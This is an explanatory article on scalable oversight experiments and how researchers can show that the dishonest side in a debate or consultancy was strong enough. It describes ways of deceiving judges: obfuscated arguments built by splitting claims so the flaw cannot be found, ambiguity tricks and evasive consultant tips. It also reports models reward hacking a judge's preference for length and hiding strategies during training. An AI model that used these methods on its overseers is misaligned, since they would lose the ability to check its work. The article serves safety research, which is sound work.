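# How to show that the dishonest side was strong enough in AI oversight experiments

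## What a null result in an oversight experiment can mean

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when the supervisor cannot fully check their work. Developers train language models largely on feedback. A person or another model rates answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one will reward both. Researchers have therefore proposed protocols, fixed procedures for questioning and arguing, that might let a weaker supervisor reach correct verdicts about a more capable party's work. They test these in oversight experiments. Every such experiment has a judge, the person or model that gives the verdict and lacks the more capable party's knowledge or skill. Most also have a dishonest side, a person or model that the researchers assign, pay or train to make the judge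 accept a wrong answer.

Suppose the dishonest side tries to deceive the judge, and the judge still gets the answers right. The protocol may have protected the judge, or the dishonest side may have been bad at deceiving, in which case almost any protocol would have worked. The verdicts look the same either way, so researchers need separate evidence of how strong the dishonest side was.

### Debate, consultancy, sandwiching and red-teaming

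*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which a judge has to answer a two-choice question about a science-fiction story without having read it, helped by two debaters who have. The stories average about 28,000 characters. Because they are fiction, general knowledge helps the judge little, and in 91% of the debates the judge began within five percentage points of 50%.

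In debate, a method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two experts argue before a judge, one for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Each turn is limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations from the story. The software marks these quotations as genuine, so a debater can misrepresent what a passage means but cannot invent one. The judge can ask questions and decides when the debate ends.

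In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model can learn to sound truthful to a rater who can't check its claims. It is the usual baseline for debate.

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight on tasks where the model outperforms the overseer but an expert can check the outcome. For the story, a non-expert would question a model that has read it, and a careful reader would then mark the answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) defines the measure as the gap between what the non-expert's supervision achieves and what an expert's would. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) applied the design to two hard question-answering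 tasks, and people got imperfect but surprisingly good answers just by talking with the model. The model in a sandwiching test may not be trying to mislead anyone, so a good score can leave deception untested.

A red team is a group of people or models that a developer asks to make a system or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses. A red team given the story, the question and access to the judge could try one argument after another until the judge chose the wrong answer, and the experiment could report how long that took.

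### Two null results and their rival explanations

An oversight experiment can produce two kinds of null result. In a no-harm null, the dishonest side does not measurably mislead the judge. In a no-difference null, the judge's accuracy does not measurably differ between two protocols, such as consultancy and debate.

An oversight experiment may find no harm because the protocol is sound and the honest debater exposed each lie, or because the dishonest side was too weak. Tests of image classifiers have the same ambiguity. An attacker searches for altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. *Increasing confidence in adversarial robustness evaluations* (2022) points out that if the search finds none, either the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak.

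The study may also have been too small. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used one of four manipulative devices: anchoring on an early claim, fallacious reasoning, jargon or sheer length. Each of 369 people then judged a single debate. Across all four devices, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the manipulation (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The individual devices had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. If the team had tested only jargon, with the same number of judges as it had for that device, it would have found no significant effect, and the result could have been misread as evidence that jargon does no harm.

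When an experiment finds no difference between two protocols, they may be equally good or equally bad, or the sample may be too small to separate them. A weak dishonest side can also produce this result. If a consultant lies so clumsily that the judge sees through the lie unaided, an opponent has nothing to correct, and debate cannot show an advantage. Michael and colleagues offer roughly this explanation for finding no difference when GPT-4 did the arguing.

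A null result may also mean that the helper, rather than the dishonest side, was weak. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared consultancy with a form of debate in which a critic agrees or disagrees with a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge model. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. These two null results are informative about critics but provide little evidence about deceivers, because no model was told to lie and the wrong answers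 were the proposer's own mistakes.

So a weak dishonest side makes a flawed protocol look safe when an experiment finds no harm, and it can hide the value of a good protocol when an experiment finds no difference.

### The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their example with prime numbers shows why this might be true. Alice, who has far more computing power than the judge, gives a false count of the primes below some huge number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then has to split it, Bob again names the false part, and after a manageable number of rounds they disagree about only a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime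 and declares the winner. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

Bob wins because he can always tell which half is false. Later theoretical work has tried to loosen this strong assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation, even when the dishonest side may use exponentially more. A persistent obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a practical amount of time. Bob may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to point to a faulty step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of such arguments among the assumptions that debate needs.

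The claim concerns optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. They left it to experiments to determine whether lying is harder in any given setting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training, and they tested models without such training as a proxy. A clumsy liar's loss to an honest opponent is poor evidence for the claim, which requires even the best liar to lose.

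The first experiment by Irving and colleagues came close to supplying that best liar. An image classifier served as judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six revealed pixels. An honest player and a liar each announced a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. A search program chose their moves, running 10,000 simulated continuations per move with full access to the judge. It tried all nine false digits for every image, and the liar was counted as winning if any of them won. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images, whereas the judge alone, shown random pixels, was right on 59.4%. Because the search was so broad, the result is evidence about lying in that game in general, though it is only a toy game. Irving and colleagues also played a version by hand, arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely hard to lie. They played informally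 and reported no measure of how good the liars were.

No program can yet run through everything a person might argue about a story, so an experiment can miss a dishonest strategy that would work. Michael and colleagues concede that there may be dishonest strategies that beat debate, but that their human debaters "are not able to figure them out, or give up too easily." Rereading the transcripts can't settle whether such a strategy exists, because a critic would have to invent it and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it.

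Results from 2026 leave the claim open. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker model judges gained nothing comparable. The debaters had no special training in debate, so neither result comes from optimal play. The shift that Liu and colleagues measured seems to count against the claim, but they rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the other side had no chance to refute the manipulation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it used reinforcement learning to train a critic to win over a weaker judge. Without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for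 length, a weakness it found only under training pressure. With a limit, debate training worked better than training without a critic.

### What counts as strength

Two of the four things a strong dishonest side needs are ability and effort. Ability is what it can do at its best, such as building a coherent misreading of the story, choosing quotations that fit it, and foreseeing the reply. Effort is how much of that ability it uses. For example, a debater paid by the hour may decide that the wrong answer is hopeless and write only two lines.

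Willingness to deceive is a separate matter, because a participant assigned to the wrong side may not really try to deceive. This is a particular concern with language models, whose developers train them to be honest. Carro and colleagues required their debater models to keep to one line of reasoning because they feared that models trained to be truthful would drift toward a shared position and express it in different words. Models may also argue less persuasively against their own beliefs, as the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests.

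The fourth part is search, meaning whether anyone found the best strategy available. A gifted and unscrupulous debater who works hard but gets one attempt per story can still miss the argument that would have worked on the judge. Liu and colleagues did some of this searching by trying every manipulated debate on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulation and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest, so their human judges faced a selected set of manipulations.

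Having more of one part does not make up for lacking another. Willingness and search can also fail together. In what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, a model in training avoids trying certain strategies that would earn high reward, so training never reinforces them. As one check, they suggest keeping one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, it was probably not holding back. They also say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

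Strictly, the dishonest side is at full strength when it plays a best response, the strategy that does best against a given opponent and judge. Let *E*(*d*) be the judge's error rate when the dishonest side plays strategy *d*, with the judge and the honest opponent held fixed, and let *d*\* be the strategy that makes *E* largest. Then *E*(*d*) ≤ *E*(*d*\*) for every *d*, so an experiment estimates a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. A no-harm null means that this bound is low, but does not show how far the worst case lies above it.

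Most studies can aim only to show strength relative to a stated reference adversary. For example, an experiment can support the claim that a university debater with the story open and an hour to spare cannot mislead this judge. That claim also covers adversaries who are no better than the debater, which is enough for some uses but not for a model that argues better than any student. The claim no longer applies if the judge or the honest opponent changes, because the adversary's best response changes with them.

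### Assay sensitivity

In a drug trial, a null result is evidence that the drug does not work only if the trial had assay sensitivity, the "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment." The term comes from guideline E10 of the International Conference on Harmonisation, which FDA published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). A trial that finds a difference has shown that it could detect one, but a trial that finds none generally offers no such proof. If a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected that it does. The second possibility is common in conditions such as depression and anxiety, where well-run trials often find no difference between a placebo and drugs that many other trials have shown to be effective.

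The guideline covers counterparts of both nulls. The counterpart of a no-harm null is a safety trial that finds no more side effects on the drug than on the placebo. To interpret that result, one must know that the trial would have detected the side effect if the drug had caused it. According to the FDA text, such a trial should ordinarily include a positive control, which is a treatment that does cause the side effect. The counterpart of a no-difference null is a trial that finds no difference between two treatments. According to the text, a trial that cannot detect real differences between treatments yields no useful comparative information.

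It also notes that researchers who hope to show a difference have a strong incentive to run a careful trial, because most kinds of carelessness blur differences, while those who hope to show no difference have much less incentive. A developer who wants its oversight protocol to pass likewise has less reason to be careful, because a half-hearted dishonest side helps the protocol pass.

### How much a null should move belief

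A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the dishonest side. Suppose a sound protocol produces a no-harm null 95% of the time, whoever the deceiver is. A flawed protocol produces one only 20% of the time against a strong dishonest side, but 80% of the time against a weak one. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the protocol is sound, and then sees a no-harm null against a strong dishonest side, should by Bayes' rule believe in the protocol with probability

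(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

If the dishonest side is weak, the 0.20 becomes 0.80 and the answer is 0.54, barely above the 0.50 the reader started with.

| Dishonest side | Chance of a no-harm null if the protocol is flawed | Belief that it is sound, after a no-harm null | Belief that it is sound, after a successful deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Weak | 80% | 54% | 20% |
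| Unknown, even odds | 50% | 66% | 9% |

The last column shows that using a weak deceiver mainly makes reassuring results less informative. When the dishonest side succeeds, belief in the protocol falls sharply whether that side was strong or weak. In the bottom row, where the deceiver's strength is unknown, a null result also raises the probability that the deceiver was weak from 50% to about 60%.

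Collecting more data of the same sort helps little. With these numbers, it would take about nine independent null results against weak dishonest sides to provide as much evidence as one null result against a strong one. Nine sessions with the same debaters would not be independent, because debaters who missed the winning argument the first time may well keep missing it.

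## Skilled human debaters as the yardstick

A null result means more when the dishonest side is strong, so researchers have tried to recruit people who argue well. Until about 2023 they had little alternative, because language models were poor at defending a false answer. Readers also have some idea of what a professional writer or a competitive debater can do. But credentials are only indirect evidence that someone can deceive a judge, and the studies differ in whether they measured that ability.

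### Freelance writers and two null results

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a minimal form of debate, with one short argument for each of two answers, shown side by side, and no replies. Their questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The wrong answer was an option that most hurried readers had chosen, or that most careful readers had named as the best distractor. They dropped questions that had no such option, so the dishonest side always had a plausible falsehood to defend.

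Freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork wrote the arguments. The researchers invited 26 of 112 applicants to a paid trial, which 24 finished, and hired the 14 they rated highest. Each writer read a story and argued for one answer to each question, in at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. About half of the assigned answers were wrong, but the writers did not know which ones until later, when they also learned how many judges had believed them and received a bonus, which was larger for a wrong answer. A writer who had misread the story could therefore argue for a wrong answer in good faith.

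The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. They saw the story alone, with the writers' quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. About half of the wrong answers had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations did not raise accuracy further (71.7%).

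Perhaps the arguments failed because neither side had to answer the other. The group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where freelancers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments. The team used a trial to choose 10 or 12 writers from 32 applicants (the paper gives both numbers). The judges, who were the better half of a pool of 32 freelancers, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% without arguments, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% after reading arguments and rebuttals. When the team changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

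Weak dishonest arguments are a poor explanation for these null results. Both studies compared judges who read arguments with judges who read none. A judge who reads a good argument for the right answer and a bad one for the wrong answer should do better than a judge who reads neither, but accuracy was slightly lower with arguments. Either the misleading arguments were about as persuasive as the honest ones, or the judges paid little attention to both.

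There is some evidence for each. In the two-turn study, four of the researchers read four randomly chosen stories and rated every argument about them from 1 to 10, giving a lower rating if they could think of a more convincing argument. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. This was an early attempt to measure search, but Parrish and colleagues do not report trying any better lies on judges, so we can't tell how close an argument rated 7 was to one that would have worked. After the single-turn study, 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said that they had stopped using the arguments or had never used them. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Still, the arguments seem to have had some effect, since judges chose an answer slightly more often when the argument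 for it was longer.

The writers also had little time. In the single-turn study, the team estimated that each story took a writer an hour, including writing about 14 arguments. If reading 5,000 words takes 20 minutes, that leaves less than three minutes per argument. The story also flatly contradicted some of the wrong answers, which put their advocates at a clear disadvantage. Other questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, so arguing for the "wrong" one was hardly deception.

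Neither study showed judges a misleading argument without its honest counterpart, so we don't know how often these writers could have deceived a reader who saw only their side. That rate would have been better evidence of their strength than the selection process or the quality ratings.

The short format is a more likely cause than weak lies, but adding a turn does not seem to be enough. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges of debates between trained language models were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Michael and colleagues point to other features of the 2022 studies. A debater who knows the exchange will end after one reply can make claims that would not hold up in another round. The judges couldn't ask questions. A judge who can skim the story may also learn more from it than from a few hundred characters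 of argument.

### Student debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues changed all of these features at once by hiding the story and letting judges ask questions and decide when to stop. They also recruited different people, so their better result has several possible causes.

The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the researchers hired half of the team. Six more were researchers on the project, three of them with competitive experience, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Their wages did not depend on the outcome, so their motive for lying well was a place on a leaderboard.

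The debaters had opportunities to improve, because everyone learned the correct answer after each session and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. Tips for dishonest consultants included saying that the story contained no evidence for the other answer if the judge asked for some, and being cooperative, especially if the judge grew suspicious. Judges also picked up tips, such as asking for the text around a quotation.

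Between February and August 2023 the team collected 413 sessions, each with a human judge. People argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, argued in 87 debates and 76 consultancies, with instructions and sample transcripts in its prompt.

When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. The team estimated that even an ideal judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

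The most useful evidence about the dishonest side comes from separating the consultants who lied from those who told the truth.

| Judge accuracy | People arguing | GPT-4 arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 74% | 80% |
| Consultancy, honest consultant | about 88% | 74% |
| Consultancy, lying consultant | 60% | 87% |

(The figure of 88% is inferred from the other two in its column, assuming that half of the consultants lied.)

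Human consultants who lied deceived the judge 40% of the time. One side of a debate always argues for the wrong answer, so the 16% of debates that judges got wrong should be compared with this 40% rather than with the 26% error rate across all consultancies. People from the same pool, lying about the same kind of story, succeeded less than half as often when an informed opponent could answer them. The judges' 84% accuracy in debates is therefore hard to attribute to liars who could not have fooled anyone.

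The researchers did not assign sessions to the two formats at random over the whole period, which weakens the comparison. They introduced consultancy only in June, when judges had months of practice with debates and almost none with consultants. Some of the 40% may reflect that inexperience. The pool of judges also changed over the months, but debate's advantage remained barely significant after the team adjusted for who was judging (*p* = 0.049).

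The researchers chose one question to illustrate the contrast. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The lying consultant and the lying debater opened with the same sentence, and both appealed to Cold War history and to a real line of Pashkov's, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The consultant's judge got the question wrong. The debate's judge gave the wrong answer a probability of 70% after the first round. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which the car and the invoice incriminate them. The judge ended at 99% for the correct answer.

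### Why the GPT-4 null says little about debate

Judges did better when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth, because its lies were clumsy enough to serve as clues. It often gave itself away when judges asked it to summarise the whole story or asked about the other answer. It also quoted little and repeated itself. When it acted as a consultant, 26% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the same session, compared with 2% for human consultants. When GPT-4 was honest, judges had no lie to catch, so they could never be sure it was honest.

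GPT-4 therefore told few successful lies for an opponent to correct. It deceived the judge in 13% of the consultancies in which it lied, so exposing every one of these lies would have raised accuracy across all its consultancies by only six or seven percentage points. About two-thirds of the judges' mistakes in GPT-4 consultancies came when the model argued for the correct answer.

In the debates, GPT-4 also played the honest side, and it was bad at that too. Judges scored how well debaters engaged with the other side's arguments on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.5 for people. Because the dishonest debater rarely needed correcting and its opponent rarely corrected anything, the experiment could have found no difference between the protocols even if debate works well against a competent liar. The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either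 direction.

These sessions also don't establish what GPT-4 was capable of. Michael and colleagues suspect that its developer's training for helpfulness and honesty made it a worse liar, and they say they may not have worked on the prompt enough to bring out its abilities. Its poor performance could therefore be due to unwillingness to deceive or an inadequate prompt as much as to a lack of ability.

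They also see a trend. When skilled people replace GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises in debate (78% to 84%) and falls in consultancy (80% to 74%), as one would expect if debate becomes more valuable as deceivers improve. But the trend has only two points, neither change was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in much besides skill. The separate results for honest and lying consultants are firmer evidence, because they show where the difference between people and GPT-4 came from.

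### Whose mistakes decided the debates

The team read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged each with one or more causes. Judging from the accuracy figures, there were about 25 of these in each format. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates (about 11), the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side, and in 33% the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

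Michael and colleagues find this encouraging. More skilled honest debaters would overlook less evidence, and experimenters could require judges to wait a round before deciding. But a more skilled consultant would be better at hiding the evidence from a judge who has nobody else to ask.

The analysis is one-sided as evidence about the dishonest debaters, because it covers only the debates in which the lie succeeded. The lie failed in roughly 130 others, and nobody searched those transcripts for a better lie. Honest debaters missed important evidence in nearly half of their defeats, even though the story supported their answer. Dishonest debaters had a harder task and probably missed opportunities too. Michael and colleagues accept that greater skill would strengthen both sides, and they call for further experiments to see which side gains more.

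How strong the dishonest debaters appear also depends on the judges' skill. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, but the students arguing the dishonest side succeeded about one time in five against the other judges.

### Obfuscated arguments

An earlier project looked for the kind of lie that debaters don't find in ordinary play. Starting in 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano staged debates about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions with counterintuitive answers. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the physics. The judges were mostly crowdworkers. After trouble with careless ones, the team admitted only people who passed a reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

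Someone would play the dishonest side as deviously as possible, and if a trick worked, the team changed the rules to block it. Early dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case, so the team made debaters state separate claims and choose one to dispute next. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice with its air bubble in another. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later moves. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

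The researchers had no remedy for the next trick, the obfuscated argument. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes long arguments for a false answer in which only a few steps are wrong. The honest debater can't find the wrong steps, and can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

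In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies their answer, then supports each of these two claims in the same way, and so on.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw becomes so hard to find. Take any claim *X* in the argument, and some proposition *B* that neither debater can settle. The liar defends *X* by asserting two things:

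1. *B* implies *X*.
2. If *B* implies *X*, then *X* is true.

Together these entail *X*. If *X* is true, both are true. If *X* is false, exactly one is false, the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. An opponent who cannot tell whether *B* is true does not know which one to attack. Suppose the liar starts from a single false claim and splits every claim in this way *d* times. The argument then rests on 2<sup>*d*</sup> claims, exactly one of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random finds the flaw with probability 2<sup>−*d*</sup>. After ten rounds, that is 1 in 1,024.

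Bob could always identify the false half in the prime-counting game, but here he would have to guess at every split, and he would almost always end up disputing a true claim. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying.

An experimenter who had stopped after the first few sessions would have seen evasive liars, fixed the rules, and perhaps concluded that honest debaters now had the advantage. The obfuscated argument emerged only after repeated attempts to beat each new set of rules. Irving and others had already pointed out, on theoretical grounds, that debate might fail where the best play requires too much computation. Barnes and Christiano observed that a dishonest person arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation.

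Even that observation rests on thin evidence. Barnes told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written some such arguments, reviewed them, and concluded that a debater could become good at making them with practice. Barnes could imagine spotting a suspicious argument in mechanics, where experience suggests which approach should be simple, but not in quantum physics. According to a reply beneath *Debate update*, nobody had systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. The project therefore identified a credible threat but did not measure how often it deceives judges.

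Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. Questions about a story may leave little room for such arguments, since one genuine quotation can often settle a point, and the judges could ask for clarification. The student debaters may also never have tried them. They were playing to win each session, often with a lie that an opponent could refute, whereas the OpenAI team was looking for ways to defeat the rules. A strategy's absence from the students' debates is therefore weak evidence that it would fail.

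### What an expert baseline can support

Competitive debating teaches people to build a case quickly for whichever side they are assigned and to adapt it to a judge. It gives less practice in defending a false account of a text while a suspicious questioner asks to see the next paragraph. Most debate motions have no established correct answer, so a debater can argue either side without lying. A year on a university team is therefore weaker evidence of strength than the 40% deception rate, which measures something close to the relevant skill. Without that figure, the student debaters, like the freelance writers of 2022, would have good credentials but an unknown ability to deceive.

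Even the 40% figure comes from consultancy, where no opponent challenges the lie. A consultant can succeed by leaving out an inconvenient passage, but in a debate the opponent will probably quote it. A dishonest debater therefore needs a story that holds up after the judge has seen the passage, and someone who is good at concealment may not be good at that. The consultancy results show that the students could deceive these judges, but not that they had found the best way to do so against an opponent.

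The debaters in the OpenAI project knew the subject, returned to the same few puzzles many times, and treated every success as a discovery. That is a better way to search for dishonest strategies than the students' single attempts on new stories. But the researchers were revising the rules rather than collecting comparable sessions, so they published no counterpart to the students' 40% success rate.

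Models can also surpass human debaters. GPT-4 was worse at lying than the students were in 2023, but models have improved greatly since. A current model can read a story in seconds, and its operator can have it draft a hundred false accounts and choose among them. The same reply beneath *Debate update* suggests that models may also produce obfuscated arguments more easily than people do. Filan put it to Barnes that if people can break a protocol, an AI surely can, but if people fail, it is unclear what would justify trusting the protocol with a powerful system. Barnes did not expect strong assurance, but hoped for something better than failed human attempts, namely principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy.

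The student debates show how often a reference adversary succeeded. With the story in front of them, these debaters misled these judges in about one debate in six. To extend that result to a current model, a developer would first need evidence that the model deceives no better than the students. One way to get it would be to have the model lie as a consultant to comparable judges and see whether it misleads them more than 40% of the time. If it does, the students' record in debate no longer indicates how often the model could mislead judges in a debate.

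## Paying the dishonest side to win

A skilled debater may not try very hard, especially when the story plainly contradicts the assigned answer. Many researchers therefore pay participants for success or rank them by it, but these incentives don't guarantee that the dishonest side tried, or that trying made its lies better.

### A score that discourages bold lies

Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to maximise a score. At the end of a debate, the judge assigns each answer a probability, and a debater whose answer gets probability *p* scores log<sub>2</sub> *p*. The score is 0 if the judge is certain of the debater's answer, −1 at 50%, and another point lower each time the probability halves. Three leaderboards ranked participants by their average scores as judges, as debaters for the correct answer and as debaters for the incorrect one. Separating the two debating roles was sensible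 because the honest side usually wins, so a shared leaderboard would have put people who often drew the wrong answer at the bottom, however well they lied.

The paper mentions no bonus for debaters, so the leaderboard was the only stated reward for a good lie.

Logarithmic scoring is useful for a judge because a judge gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. But a debater isn't reporting a belief, and for them logarithmic scoring amounts to strong risk aversion.

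An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. A dishonest debater can choose between two lies. The safe one always leaves the judge giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.30. The bold one brings the judge to 0.90 three times in ten, but otherwise the judge sees through it and ends at 0.05. The bold lie's average score is

0.3 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.90 + 0.7 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.05 ≈ −3.07.

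| Lie | Average final probability of the wrong answer | Average log score | Judges deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.300 | −1.74 | 0% |
| Bold | 0.305 | −3.07 | 30% |

A debater who wants a high log score should tell the safe lie, and one who earns a bonus for each win should tell the bold one. The two lies leave almost the same average probability, so the gap in score comes from the log score's penalty on risk. With these numbers, the bold lie would have to work 62% of the time to become the better choice under the log score.

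The same debater, with the same two lies available, would make the protocol look perfect under one rule and 70% accurate under the other. If the experiment measures harm by wrong verdicts, a debater that plays the log-score game flawlessly may still not be playing a best response.

The rule also rewards a debater for losing by less. Raising the judge's probability for the debater's answer from 5% to 10% adds as much to the score as raising it from 45% to 90%, although only the second changes the verdict. The game is also not zero-sum under this rule, whereas in the theory of debate one side's gain is the other's loss. The two debaters' scores add up to −2 when the judge is undecided and to less when the judge is sure of either answer, so their combined score is highest when the judge is left at 50%.

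It is unclear how much this mattered in practice. Michael and colleagues did not compare scoring rules, and competitive debaters may have ignored the arithmetic and simply tried to win. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the software withheld each speech until both were in to keep the delay from revealing who was lying. The extra time is weak evidence that the dishonest debaters made an effort, since they may have taken longer because their task was harder.

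### What money does to performance

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments with no, low or high pay for performance. The most common result was that pay had no effect on average performance, though higher pay usually reduced the variance. When pay helped, it was typically in judgment tasks where more effort gives better answers.

Camerer and Hogarth compare effort to labour and knowledge and skill to capital, with the task determining how much each contributes. A bonus can buy more effort during a session, but not knowledge and skill that take years to build. Deceiving a judge about a story takes both. Rereading the story for a usable quotation mostly takes effort, whereas inventing a false reading that withstands an informed opponent's rebuttal probably depends more on knowledge and skill. A bonus should therefore reduce the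 number of two-line arguments from debaters who have given up. It is less likely to produce lies that nobody would otherwise have thought of, and the worst case depends on such lies.

A small bonus can even make people perform worse than no bonus. In the best-known example, from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students in Haifa 60 shekels each to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students offered no bonus averaged 28 correct answers. Those offered an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, and those offered one or three shekels averaged 34 to 35. In a second experiment, pairs of school pupils collected donations for charity. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels, pairs promised 1% of the donations raised 154, and pairs promised 10% raised 219. Gneezy's later review, *Experimental methods revisiting*, concludes that incentives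 sometimes raise effort and reduce noise, but the effect depends on context, and low pay can undermine intrinsic motivation.

The student debaters were already motivated by their ranking and perhaps by their pride as debaters. Fifty cents per deceived judge might have added nothing, or might have made the contest feel like badly paid work. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment with a bonus of about that size. Human persuaders earned $15 an hour plus $1 each time they talked someone into choosing their preferred option. The condition for earning the bonus was very clear, but the average persuader's bonus was $0.55, which is small compared with the hourly wage.

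### Whether motivated liars lie better

Effort usually helps someone who is adding up numbers. A liar who tries too hard may look like one.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Many of the liars in these studies were college students whom a researcher had told to lie. A high rate of successful deception therefore doesn't require an exceptional liar, because it can come from judges who are bad at detecting lies.

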